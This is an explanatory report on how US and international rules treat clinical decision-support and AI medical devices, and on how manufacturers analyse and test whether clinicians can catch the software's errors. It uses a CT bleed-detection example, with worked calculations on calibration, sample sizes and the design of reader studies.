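In US law, the human role helps decide whether some software is a medical device at all. Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the definition in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on 29 January, explains how it interprets the exclusion. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria in the statute are, and software escapes device regulation only if it meets all of them:

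1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
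4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The CT software analyses a medical image, so it fails the first criterion however carefully the radiologist checks its output. The insulin app fails the third because its user is a patient. The FDA gives a very similar example, a calculator that bases insulin doses on carbohydrate intake, which also fails the fourth because the decision is time-critical. The meal photo may count as a medical image too, since the agency includes images taken for other purposes if software analyses them for a medical purpose.

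The FDA's advice on meeting the fourth criterion covers what a clinician needs in order to check a recommendation, so it is useful even to manufacturers whose products fail the other criteria. The developer should identify the intended users and patients, list the input data, and describe in plain language how it built and validated the algorithm, including the data it used and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the output should show relevant facts and gaps, such as a missing or corrupted input. To avoid overloading the clinician, the developer should put the most important information for the decision first.

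Another of the agency's examples shows how demanding these recommendations are. Software uses a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, to list options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and clearly identified its purpose and users, and the decision is not urgent. The software still doesn't meet the agency's recommendations, because the clinician can't tell what information it took from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced its output.

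Yet a developer could follow all of this advice without showing that clinicians catch errors. The statutory test depends on what the developer intends the software to enable, and the FDA adds only that some developers may need to do usability testing. A clinician can know how well an algorithm performed in trials and still not notice when it is wrong about a patient. The patient-specific information is probably more useful for catching errors, since a note that a potassium result is missing gives the clinician something definite to check.

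### Urgent decisions

Under the guidance, software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from ordinary clinical data, but it does intend to regulate the same software if the prediction covers the next 24 hours.

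Law firms disagreed about whether the FDA had relaxed its position in January. The 2022 version discussed automation bias and urgency under the third criterion. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) said that the FDA had removed this discussion and that "walking back these factors" allowed more software to escape regulation. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) said that the FDA had moved the discussion to the fourth criterion, and that listing time-critical software as failing both criteria changed nothing in practice. Covington also concluded that the overall approach to urgent decisions was the same.

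The guidance text shows that Gonzalez, Newberger and Covington are right. The passages on automation bias and time-sensitive tasks both appear under the fourth criterion, and failing any one criterion is enough to make software a device. Sheppard Mullin was right that the discussion had been removed from the third criterion but wrong about the effect. A leftover reference to urgency under the third criterion in the 6 January version added to the confusion. The law firm Polsinelli, in the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), thought it might be an oversight. The FDA deleted such a reference on 29 January and called the deletion a minor correction.

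The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This change doesn't help software for emergencies, because that software must still meet the fourth criterion. As Covington points out, the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", so a developer whose software predicts events over the next week has little guidance on whether the term applies.

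Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with only a 2004 aeronautics article. The criticism is fair. The agency states that automation bias increases in urgent situations, but Rosbach's small pathology experiment did not clearly confirm this. The FDA's other reason, that a clinician may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation, is better because it applies however resistant she is to automation bias.

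### The FDA's two-axis scheme for generative AI

In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that puts forward a more graded way to think about the human role. It covers devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce content such as text or images. FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not communicate any regulatory expectations. The paper had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS published *GenAI*, a report on the responses.

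The scheme has two axes, and risk increases along both. One is how serious the consequences could be if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The other is what the software does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four steps on this axis as non-directive, action directing, action taking with a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous. According to MedTech Dive, a score for future cardiovascular risk is an example of the lowest-risk activity. Fully autonomous software is at the other end, but its risk may depend on whether it prescribes antibiotics for a throat infection or starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

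A manufacturer can't make its device less directive just by rewording the output. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that, in the FDA's view, an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may make no difference. If the insulin app used generative AI, displaying "6 units" would therefore direct action regardless of any disclaimer. The CT flag would be harder to classify because it strongly implies an action without naming one.

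Lenz compares the scheme with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which covers the probability of harm as well as its severity. She reasons that as software becomes more autonomous, oversight decreases and harm from a wrong output becomes more likely. This assumes that the human check works. If a clinician cannot verify a risk score, a wrong score may affect treatment almost as surely as an automated action would. Hall Render reports that the FDA raised part of this problem when it asked how to treat measurements and laboratory tests whose users may be unable to judge whether the output is correct. The scheme would be more useful if it also accounted for how often the intended user detects a wrong output.

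Generative AI devices may have too large a range of possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing methods, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The FDA is considering an approach loosely modelled on clinician exams and licensing. A developer would test the finished device on set tasks, then confirm the results in real or realistic clinical conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. This is safe, but it can't show whether clinicians would catch the device's errors.

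Once a device is on sale, its developer could repeat the tests and have independent clinicians review samples of the output. The FDA asked whether such monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before sale. If a device is built on another company's model, that company could send the FDA confidential information about the model's limitations, but the device's manufacturer would still have to show that the device is safe. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA did not say how much evidence it would expect at each level of risk, or how these levels correspond to existing device classes.

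### How good the check has to be

Article 14 and the FDA's documents set no figure for how many errors the human must catch, but a manufacturer can calculate one for its own device. Suppose that a radiologist working without the CT software misses 8 of every 100 bleeds. The software flags 90 of the 100. With it, she can miss a bleed by wrongly dismissing a true flag or by overlooking a bleed that has no flag. If she dismisses 2% of the 90 true flags, she misses 1.8 bleeds that way. If she catches a share *c* of the 10 unflagged bleeds, she misses 10(1 − *c*) of those. In total:

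Misses with the software = 10(1 − *c*) + 1.8

The software reduces missed bleeds only if this total is below 8, so 10(1 − *c*) must be less than 6.2 and *c* must be greater than 0.38.

| Share of unflagged bleeds she catches | Bleeds missed per 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8 |
| 60% | 5.8 |
| 38% | 8.0 |
| 20% | 9.8 |
| 0% | 11.8 |

Although she finds 92% of bleeds unaided, she may catch fewer than 38% of those the software misses. She may search less carefully when there is no flag, and the software's misses are likely to include faint bleeds that she would often miss too. In the extreme case, all 8 bleeds she misses unaided are among the 10 the software misses. She would then catch only 20% of the unflagged bleeds even if she searched as carefully as ever, and would miss more bleeds with the software than without it. In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, only the very experienced radiologists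 resisted wrong suggestions more than 38% of the time. Rating a mammogram differs from finding a bleed, but the manufacturer ought to measure *c* rather than assume it.

How often she dismisses true flags also matters. If she dismissed 5% of them, she would miss 4.5 bleeds and would have to catch more than 65% of the unflagged ones for the software to help. If she dismissed 9%, she would miss 8.1, and the software would do harm even if she found every unflagged bleed. She could plausibly reach that rate if she got into the habit of dismissing flags quickly because half of them are false.

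More sensitive software makes the requirement easier to meet. If it flagged 95 of the 100 bleeds and she dismissed 2% of those flags, she would miss at most 6.9 bleeds, the five the software missed and the 1.9 she dismissed. She would do better with the software than without it, although the software alone would miss only five.

This calculation covers only missed bleeds, not false alarms or speed. Software that doesn't reduce misses might still be worth buying if flagged patients get treatment an hour sooner, but the manufacturer should then claim faster treatment and make no claim about detection.

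### Whether the role is real

A manufacturer can specify a role in detail and still give it to someone who cannot perform it. Answering five questions before the design goes further should reveal most of these cases.

1. Does she have information that could reveal an error? The radiologist has the whole scan. The app's user knows what is on her plate, but usually not what it weighs.
2. Does she have time to use it? A radiologist who reads 80 scans in an eight-hour shift has six minutes for each, less any phone calls. If a careful search takes seven, she can't do what the manufacturer assumes.
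3. Is she competent to do the task without the device? A junior doctor covering the emergency department at night may not read head scans well enough to dispute a missing flag.
4. Does she have the authority to disagree? A radiologist who needs a senior colleague's permission to dismiss a flag will probably dismiss too few.
5. Does she have a workable alternative? The radiologist can report what she sees on the scan. The app's user may doubt the six units, but she still has to inject something before she eats, and if she has never learned to count carbohydrate, she will probably inject six.

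## Finding the ways an output can be misread

A radiologist can have the time, skill and authority to check the CT software and still misunderstand its output. For example, she may take a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance of a bleed when only about 20% of the scans with that score contain one. Nothing on the screen shows her the mistake, so she has no reason to look again. The manufacturer should search for misreadings like this before it tests the finished software with users, because a screen is much cheaper to change while it is still a sketch.

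### From a description of the users to a list of requirements

The main standard for finding ways an output can be misread is IEC's *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2015), known as IEC 62366-1. The amended edition, IEC (2020), keeps the same process. The standard covers normal use, which includes both correct use and use errors. Manufacturers therefore need to consider both a radiologist who misreads a score and one who harms a patient by doing exactly what the screen suggests.

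The process starts with a use specification, which describes who will use the device, on which patients and in what conditions. For the CT software, it might describe radiologists and trainees who read up to 80 adult head scans in a shift, often at night and between phone calls. If it mentions only "qualified radiologists", the team will probably overlook the errors that trainees are most likely to make.

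Next, the manufacturer lists the features of the user interface that affect safety and the use errors each could lead to. For the CT software, these features include the flag, the score, the heat map, the order of the worklist and the empty space where a flag would appear. The manufacturer also identifies hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and the situations in which patients could be exposed to them. A missing flag is a hazard, and it becomes a hazardous situation when the patient has a bleed and the radiologist is relying on the software to find it.

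From this material, the manufacturer writes hazard-related use scenarios, which are sequences of tasks that could end in harm. In one, a trainee with nine scans waiting at 3 a.m. opens an unflagged scan, looks through it in 90 seconds and reports it as clear, missing a thin layer of blood against the skull. A designer could do nothing with "User overlooks bleed", which describes the same event without these details.

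The manufacturer then chooses which scenarios to include in the summative test. IEC's companion guidance covers selection by severity of harm and by other circumstances. The manufacturer also writes interface requirements that testers can verify. For example, a tester can easily check "the worklist shall show 'not analysed' beside any scan the software has not processed", but not "the worklist shall be clear". Designers then build the interface, test prototypes with small groups of users and revise it until it is ready for the summative test.

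This work feeds into the risk management process in ISO 14971, which also covers risks that involve no user, such as a computer fault. The risk analysis includes the use scenarios as ways harm can arise. If the risk team decides that a scenario needs a control that changes the screen, the control goes back to the designers as an interface requirement. The summative test then provides evidence of whether the control works, which the team needs to judge the remaining risk. Complaints and incidents after sale can reopen the analysis.

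### What the AI supplements add

Neither standard deals specifically with AI. In 2023 the US standards body AAMI and its British counterpart BSI jointly published a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, called AAMI TIR34971 or BS/AAMI 34971 (AAMI, 2023). ISO/TS 24971-2, an international document that builds on that guide, followed in June 2026. ISO (2026) describes it as guidance for use alongside ISO 14971.

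NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) considers the most useful part of the ISO final draft to be a 15-row table of hazards, harms and possible controls, which lists overtrust as a hazard. The draft also recommends that the risk team include someone trained in usability engineering, who should consider how users might interpret the output in a biased way. But NSF points out that the draft rarely explains how to measure the problems it lists, so a manufacturer will have to find out for itself how much the radiologists using its software overtrust it.

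IEC 62366-1 has no equivalent supplement yet, but work on one began on 3 August 2026, according to DIN's *IEC/CD TS 62366-3*. Under joint EU guidance on the device rules and the AI Act, manufacturers are already expected to extend their usability work to automation bias and the user's ability to override the output (OpenRegulatory, *MDCG 2025-6*, 2026).

### Perceiving, understanding and acting

For each task, analysts ask whether the user could fail to perceive the information, misunderstand it or act wrongly on it. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) illustrates this with a blood glucose meter. The user inserts a test strip, pricks a finger, applies the blood, waits, reads the number, interprets it and decides what to do. An analyst who stopped when the number appeared would miss the last three tasks, which are the ones that involve the output.

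The FDA revised this guidance in August 2026, but Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) found that the revision mostly changed terminology and left the agency's core expectations unchanged.

A flag on a head scan can fail at any of the three stages. The radiologist may not see it because it is in a column that has scrolled off her screen. She may see it but overestimate how often flags are right. Or she may interpret it correctly but type her finding into the wrong patient's report. Making the flag bigger and redder would help with the first error, probably make the second worse, and do nothing about the third.

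The FDA calls a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm to the patient or user. Harm includes compromised medical care, so interpreting the CT software's output is a critical task even though the software never touches the patient. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, notes that critical tasks largely correspond to IEC 62366-1's hazard-related use scenarios, so a manufacturer should be able to use one analysis for both the US and the EU.

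### Why severity comes before probability

ISO 14971 weighs both probability and severity, but FDA considers severity the more meaningful guide to which use errors need fixing. This is because the probability of use errors is very difficult to determine, and many errors are discovered only by watching people use the device.

A guess can be far wrong. The CT software leaves 100 bleeds unflagged in every 10,000 scans. If the risk team guesses that radiologists will overlook 1% of those, it expects one missed bleed and may decide that no control is needed. If radiologists did as badly with unflagged bleeds as Dratsch's moderately experienced readers did with wrong suggestions, they would miss about 75 of the 100.

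Severity is less useful for deciding where to start, because almost any misread head scan could kill someone. The team can prioritize severe errors using frequencies it has measured, such as how many bleeds the software misses or how many of the scans it receives are of children. It should not remove an error from the list based on a guessed frequency.

### A use-related risk analysis for the CT software

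The use-related risk analysis collects all this in a table. In *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, a presentation on the FDA's latest guidance, Fiala and Maiorana (2026) explained that the analysis should include every user task, identify the critical ones and be updated as the design changes.

The table below lists six ways to misread the CT software's output. Manufacturers usually define their own severity scale. In this one, 5 means death, 4 means permanent injury and 3 means an injury that needs treatment. Each score is for the worst harm the error could realistically cause. All six errors involve critical tasks.

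| Use error | Cause | Harm | Severity | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologist takes an unflagged scan as clear | A missing flag looks like a negative result | She misses a bleed and the patient dies | 5 | Hide the software's marks until she has recorded her own reading |
| She stops searching after the flagged bleed | The flag seems to answer the question | She misses a second bleed and the patient dies | 5 | Require an entry for each region of the head before she signs the report |
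| She reads a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of a bleed | The score runs from 0 to 1, as a probability does | Doctors reverse a blood thinner needlessly and the patient has a stroke | 4 | Replace the score with the share of similar scans that contained a bleed |
| She reads a heat map as the outline of the bleed | The coloured area has a visible edge | A surgeon operates on a bleed that is smaller than it looked | 4 | Replace the heat map with an arrow |
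| She relies on the output for a child, although the manufacturer tested only adults | The software accepts any head scan and the output looks the same | She misses a bleed and the child dies | 5 | Withhold the output for patients under 18 |
| She applies a result to the wrong scan | The result appears in a separate window after she has opened the next scan | A patient's bleed goes untreated and he dies | 5 | Show each result only inside the scan it belongs to |

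A full analysis would also give the hazardous situation for each error and the test that will show whether the control works.

Some of these controls have drawbacks. Requiring an entry for each region of the head adds time to every scan, and after a few weeks the radiologist may fill in the entries by habit without looking. The manufacturer should watch people use a prototype before relying on this control.

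The heat map error is easy to underestimate because the coloured patch is in roughly the right place. Many heat maps start as a coarse grid that software then stretches and smooths to fit the image. If a grid of 16 by 16 squares covers a scan 25 centimetres wide, each square is about 16 millimetres across, so the map can't show the edge of a bleed 5 millimetres thick. Small errors in width also cause large errors in volume, which surgeons consider when deciding whether to operate. A bleed that is 3 centimetres across but looks like 4 will seem to have more than twice its real volume.

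### What a score of 0.7 means

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the finding is present, so that about 70% of the scans that score 0.7 contain a bleed. Software can be very good at telling bleeds from clear scans without being calibrated. Suppose the manufacturer squared every score and the cut-off. A 0.7 would become 0.49, but the scans would stay in the same order and the software would flag the same ones, so its sensitivity and specificity wouldn't change. A radiologist therefore can't work out from those two figures whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a bleed.

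A calibrated score can also stop being calibrated when the software moves to a new hospital. Developers often collect extra scans with bleeds so that the model has enough to learn from. Suppose the manufacturer calibrated the score on a collection in which half the scans contained a bleed. To find out what 0.7 means elsewhere, we can convert probabilities to odds, which are the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it isn't:

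Odds at the hospital = odds implied by the score × (odds of a bleed among the hospital's scans ÷ odds of a bleed in the manufacturer's collection)

A score of 0.7 implies odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. In the manufacturer's collection, the odds of a bleed were 1. At a hospital where 100 of 1,000 scans contain a bleed, they are 100 ÷ 900, or 0.111. The odds for a scan with this score at that hospital are therefore 2.33 × 0.111 = 0.259, which is a probability of 0.259 ÷ 1.259, or about 21%.

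| Where the scan comes from | Scans with a bleed | Chance of a bleed at a score of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's collection | 50% | 70% |
| First hospital | 10% | 21% |
| Second hospital | 2% | 5% |

The same number on the same screen can therefore mean "probably a bleed" or "almost certainly not".

The formula assumes that only the frequency of bleeds differs between places. If a hospital also sees fainter bleeds, or uses a different scanner, someone has to measure the calibration there by grouping scans with similar scores and counting how many contained a bleed. This takes many scans. If 8 of 40 scans with a score near 0.7 contained a bleed, the best estimate is 20%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 10% and 35%. The manufacturer may need to pool results from several hospitals with similar patients, or show a range.

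Even a well-calibrated figure would not stop the radiologist from treating it as independent evidence, as those in Agarwal's experiment did.

### Safer design before warnings

Annex I of the MDR sets the order in which a manufacturer must choose risk controls. The manufacturer must first eliminate or reduce the risk through safer design. For risks it can't eliminate, it must, where appropriate, take protective measures such as alarms. It then provides safety information, including warnings, and trains users where appropriate. ISO 14971 uses the same order. FDA prefers design changes because users may not have the labelling to hand when they need it, and because training depends on memory.

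The score shows why this order makes sense. If the screen replaces the 0.7 with "about 1 in 5 scans like this at your hospital had a bleed", the radiologist has the figure she needs and no longer has a score to misread. If the manufacturer instead prints "this score is not a probability" beside each 0.7, she still has to decide what to do about the scan without a better figure, and after a few hundred scans she will probably stop noticing the warning.

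The warning about children would be a line in the instructions saying that the software is for adults only. If 30 of every 1,000 scans are of children, the radiologist would have to remember the restriction about once every 33 scans, perhaps weeks after last reading it. The software can instead check the date of birth in the image file every time. That check would fail if the date were missing or wrong, so the software should also withhold its output when it can't establish the patient's age.

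But withholding the output leaves the child's scan without a flag, and the radiologist may take it as clear, which is the first error in the table. The manufacturer therefore has to make "not analysed" look different from "analysed, no flag". ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether a control introduces new risks. This check is particularly important for software that displays information, because removing an output changes what the user sees.

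Some exclusions are harder to automate. For example, the manufacturer may not have tested the software on patients who have had brain surgery, and the image file may not record the operation. The software could detect signs of surgery, such as a metal plate, and ask the radiologist to confirm before it shows a result. This is a protective measure because it alerts her to the risk without removing it. A warning in the instructions is still worth including for patients whose surgery left no such signs, but the manufacturer shouldn't expect much from it.

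### When the output is generated text

Suppose a new version of the CT software drafts the radiologist's report. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) warned that generative models can produce false content that looks authentic to users. The draft may include the sentence "the ventricles are normal in size" because the model measured them or because most reports contain that sentence, and the radiologist can't tell which from the words alone. Linking each sentence to the part of the scan it describes would help her check. In Chanda's dermatology experiment, however, physicians more often accepted a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it.

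Omissions are harder to catch. If the draft describes a bleed correctly but leaves out a skull fracture, she could compare every sentence with the scan and find nothing wrong. A fixed template with a field for each structure would show some omissions as blanks, but it can't help with findings that nobody thought to give a field. To catch those, she has to read the scan before the draft.

The same model may also give different answers to the same input. Two doctors who open the same scan could see different drafts, and a radiologist who reopens it could find that a sentence she relied on is gone. Saving the first draft with the scan prevents this confusion, but that draft may still be wrong. Variation also makes errors harder for the manufacturer to find. If the model omits the fracture in 5% of its drafts of a scan, a developer who generates one draft has a 5% chance of seeing the omission.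 The chance rises to 64% with 20 drafts and reaches 95% with about 60.

The new ISO supplement does not help here because it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF criticises the exclusion as hard to apply. For example, a language model that may answer only "bleed" or "no bleed" behaves much like an ordinary classifier, and its manufacturer has to decide whether the exclusion applies and justify the decision. ISO 14971 itself applies whether or not the supplement excludes the device.

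### How an analysis fails

A manufacturer can list 40 use errors and still leave out the ones that matter. The list might include clicking the wrong menu, forgetting to log out and closing the window too early, but not a radiologist misunderstanding what a missing flag means. Misreadings are harder to list than errors with buttons because nobody can see them happen, and the radiologist may never find out she made one. For the same reason, complaint files and incident databases, which FDA recommends searching for known problems, probably contain few misreadings.

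The choice of analysis method can also affect which misreadings a team finds. In failure mode and effects analysis, the team starts with the user's interactions and asks how each could go wrong, so it may focus on clicks and keystrokes. In fault tree analysis, the team works backwards from the harm, such as a bleed missing from the report. The software and the radiologist could both have missed the bleed, she could have dismissed a correct flag, the flag could have appeared on another patient's scan, or the software could have been off and she took the blank screen to mean there was no bleed. The last three causes depend on how she interpreted the screen, and the first may too.

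A more serious mistake is to list the radiologist as the control for the software's errors. For a missed bleed, the team writes "radiologist reviews every scan" in the last column of the table and marks the risk as acceptable. But the radiologist may also miss the bleeds that the software doesn't flag, so the team needs evidence that she catches enough of them.

According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the FDA's 2026 definition limits abnormal use to conscious, deliberate acts or omissions that violate normal use and that no further reasonable change to the interface could control. A tired radiologist who trusts a blank screen does not meet this definition, because the mistake is not deliberate. Some teams may be tempted to classify such misreadings as abnormal use anyway, since IEC 62366-1 does not require them to assess abnormal use.

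An analysis can also go out of date even when the screen stays the same. Fiala and Maiorana gave the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer changes how well the algorithm detects lesions but not the interface, users or labelling, it needs to send the FDA only a conclusion and a short summary of its human factors work. They added that this affects what the manufacturer submits and does not reduce the testing a device needs.

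Suppose an update to the CT software lowers the cut-off, so that the software flags 95 of the 100 bleeds but also 180 of the 900 clear scans. Only 95 of its 275 flags are now right, or about 35%, compared with 50% before. The flag looks the same, so a radiologist who has learned from experience that half the flags are right will now overestimate the chance that a flagged scan shows a bleed.

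## Testing whether users read the output correctly

The manufacturer has to watch people use the software to find out whether the controls in its use-related risk analysis work. It needs a usability test to show whether representative users can carry out the critical tasks, such as noticing that the software has not analysed a scan, and a reader study to show whether clinicians make more accurate decisions with the device than without it.

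A device can do well in a usability test and badly in a reader study, or the reverse. All 15 radiologists in a usability test might find the flag, explain it correctly and know how to dismiss it, yet detect no more bleeds with the software than they did before. Or a reader study might show that 20 radiologists find four more bleeds in every 100 on average, but that average would not show that three of them believe an unflagged scan needs only a glance.

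### Formative and summative tests

Manufacturers run formative tests on sketches and prototypes during design, typically with five to eight people from each user group, according to slides from the National Academies. In a cognitive walk-through, a team member takes a radiologist through the screens and asks what she thinks each one means. In simulated use, she works through a set of scans more independently. She can think aloud in either test. If she says that a scan must be fine because it has no flag, the designers learn that the blank space where a flag would appear is misleading. The FDA warns manufacturers not to use these tests to estimate how common a problem is, because the participants may be unusually careful and the prototype may differ from the final design.

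The summative test, which the FDA calls human factors validation, comes at the end. The FDA expects participants who represent the real users to perform every critical task on the final interface in realistic conditions. It recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. Groups are distinct if they perform different tasks or differ in ways that would probably affect how they use the device. The CT manufacturer should therefore probably recruit 15 radiologists and 15 trainees. Adults and children who use the insulin app would count as separate groups. A manufacturer's employees should not take part, and for a US submission the participants should live in the US.

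Participants should receive only the training that real users would get. Because people forget what they learn, the FDA recommends a gap, which may be an hour or several days, between training and testing. Thinking aloud is not acceptable in a summative test because people don't normally work that way. Participants may consult the instructions if real users would have them, but nobody should tell them to.

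### What 15 participants can show

If 10% of radiologists would take a missing flag to mean that a scan is clear, a test with 15 radiologists has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.9^15) of showing this mistake at least once. If only 1% would make the mistake, the chance is just 14%.

Now suppose the manufacturer has run the test and nobody made the mistake. The highest error rate that is still plausible is usually taken as the rate *p* at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

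(1 − *p*)^15 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

Even after a clean test, then, up to 18% of radiologists might make the mistake. Larger tests narrow this down slowly.

| Participants | Chance of seeing a 10% error at least once | Highest plausible error rate if nobody makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 4.9% |
| 299 | Almost 100% | 1% |

The FDA's minimum of 15 participants draws on an experiment that Faulkner published in 2003, in which 60 people used the same piece of software. Groups of 15 drawn from those 60 found 97% of the known problems on average, and every group found at least 90%. The known problems were probably only those that came up among the 60, so these results don't contradict the much less favorable calculation above. A problem that affects 1% of users has a 55% chance of affecting none of 60 people, and it would then not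 have been counted as a known problem.

The FDA wants manufacturers to use a summative test to find out which part of the interface caused each error and whether they can fix it, not to measure error rates. It does not accept a pass mark, such as 90% of users completing a task, as proof of safety. According to the National Academies slides, some manufacturers had reported beating such targets without explaining the remaining failures.

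A summative test can therefore show that a screen misleads people, and a single error may be reason enough to change it, but the test cannot show that misreadings are rare. If 2,000 radiologists use the CT software and 5% of them (100) misunderstand the missing flag, a test with 15 participants has a 46% chance of including no one who misunderstands it. Each of the 100 may also repeat the mistake on every unflagged scan, because a misunderstanding, unlike a slip of the mouse, carries over to the next case.

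### Understanding, pressure and interviews

If a radiologist correctly reports an unflagged scan as clear, an observer can't tell whether she searched it properly or trusted the missing flag. The FDA recommends testing information that users have to understand with knowledge tasks, which are open-ended, neutrally worded questions. "What does it mean when a scan has no flag?" is neutral, whereas "Could an unflagged scan still contain a bleed?" hints at the answer. The manufacturer could also ask how many of ten flagged scans she would expect to contain a bleed, and for which patients she should ignore the software. It should ask these questions after she has finished the scans, because asking earlier would make her more careful.

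Users who correctly answer questions about a device may still use it incorrectly. In an FDA example, several people testing a blood glucose meter had read the warning about infection and knew the risk, but didn't disinfect the skin before pricking it because "that's just not how I do it".

The test should also include any distractions, poor lighting or competing tasks that could affect use. For the CT software, the manufacturer could give a radiologist ten waiting scans and an hour to read them, then have the emergency department phone when she is halfway through one. When she returns to the scan, she may not remember whether she had finished searching it, and may assume she had because the software flagged nothing. The time limit is meant to create realistic pressure, but the FDA considers speed a meaningful measure of success only if it matters clinically.

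Afterwards, an interviewer asks each participant about every error and every close call, meaning an error she corrected before it could do harm. Suppose two radiologists miss the same unflagged bleed. One says she took the missing flag to mean the scan was clear. The other says she saw a bright patch and thought it was bone. A clearer screen might have helped the radiologist who trusted the missing flag, but probably not the one who misjudged the patch. The interviews can't replace observation, because some participants never notice their errors.

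Sometimes the interview shows that the test itself caused the error, for example because the borrowed workstation had an unfamiliar mouse. The manufacturer can then discount that error. But if it attributes many errors to the test, the test was probably too unrealistic, and the manufacturer may have to run another.

When a test reveals a serious error that a better design could prevent, the manufacturer can't satisfy the FDA by promising a fix in the next version. It can rely on a warning or more training only if new test data show that this works. The new test can be limited to the tasks that the change affects.

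### How reader studies work

Most reader studies of imaging software use a multi-reader, multi-case design, in which several clinicians read the same cases with and without the device. In the crossover version, each radiologist reads every scan twice, some weeks apart so that she is unlikely to remember it. Half the radiologists start with the software. In the sequential version, she records her opinion, sees the output and can revise it immediately. The sequential version is quicker and shows how the output changed her opinion, but she may search less carefully at first because she knows she will see the output.

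The researchers need to know which scans contain a bleed. They might ask a panel of experts who have not seen the software's output, or check later scans of the same patients. Readers often score how suspicious each scan looks, and researchers summarise the scores as the area under the curve. This is the chance that a reader gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with a bleed than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But a patient's treatment depends on whether the radiologist reports a bleed, so the study should also give sensitivity and specificity.

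The analysis has to allow for differences between scans as well as between readers. If ten radiologists each read the same 100 scans, they produce 1,000 readings, but those readings are not independent. If the software helps with only one kind of bleed, and five of the scans show it, all ten radiologists may do better on those five. That would give 50 improved readings from five patients, and another set of 100 scans might include no patients with that kind of bleed.

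Clinicians also behave differently in a study than at work, which researchers call the laboratory effect. In a study, no patient is waiting, mistakes harm nobody, and radiologists know someone will score them. Comparing their results with and without the software under the same conditions removes some of this effect, but not the part that changes how they use the output.

The mix of cases has exactly this kind of influence. Manufacturers often add extra bleeds to a reader study, because otherwise they would need a very large number of scans. With the same 90% sensitivity and specificity, this changes what the CT software's output means:

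| | Ordinary work | Study in which half the scans have a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right | 50% | 90% |
| Unflagged scans that contain a bleed | 1.2% | 10% |

A reader who notices this will sensibly accept most flags and search the unflagged scans carefully. Both habits make the software look safer than it would be in ordinary work, where she would dismiss more correct flags and search unflagged scans less carefully.

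Usability testing has a similar weakness. *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* criticises the medical device usability framework for focusing mainly on laboratory settings. The FDA does recommend testing in actual use when a simulation would be inadequate. It also cautions that people in clinical studies usually have different training and closer supervision than ordinary users.

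### Testing the oversight itself

A manufacturer can adapt a reader study to measure how well clinicians catch the device's errors, but there is little tested advice on how to do this. In 2026, Mathias, Schmitt and colleagues published a practical guide in *NEJM AI* to evaluating human factors risks in AI devices. TU Dresden (2026), where several of them work, said they still had to test their recommendations on real devices.

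For the CT software, the study could work like this:

1. The team collects scans from hospitals that did not supply training data, and includes some on which it knows the software's output is wrong. Real errors are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot.
2. It keeps wrong outputs about as common as in ordinary work. In every 1,000 scans, there would be 10 missed bleeds and 90 false flags.
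3. It tells the radiologists what the instructions for use will tell them about accuracy, but not which outputs are wrong.
4. It records each radiologist's decision and confidence before she sees the output, and again afterwards.
5. It then reveals the wrong outputs and interviews her about those she followed.

Recording the radiologist's decision before the output appears works for software that hides its marks until she has read the scan. If the marks appear immediately, recording her decision first would change how she works, so the manufacturer should compare readings of the same scans with and without the software.

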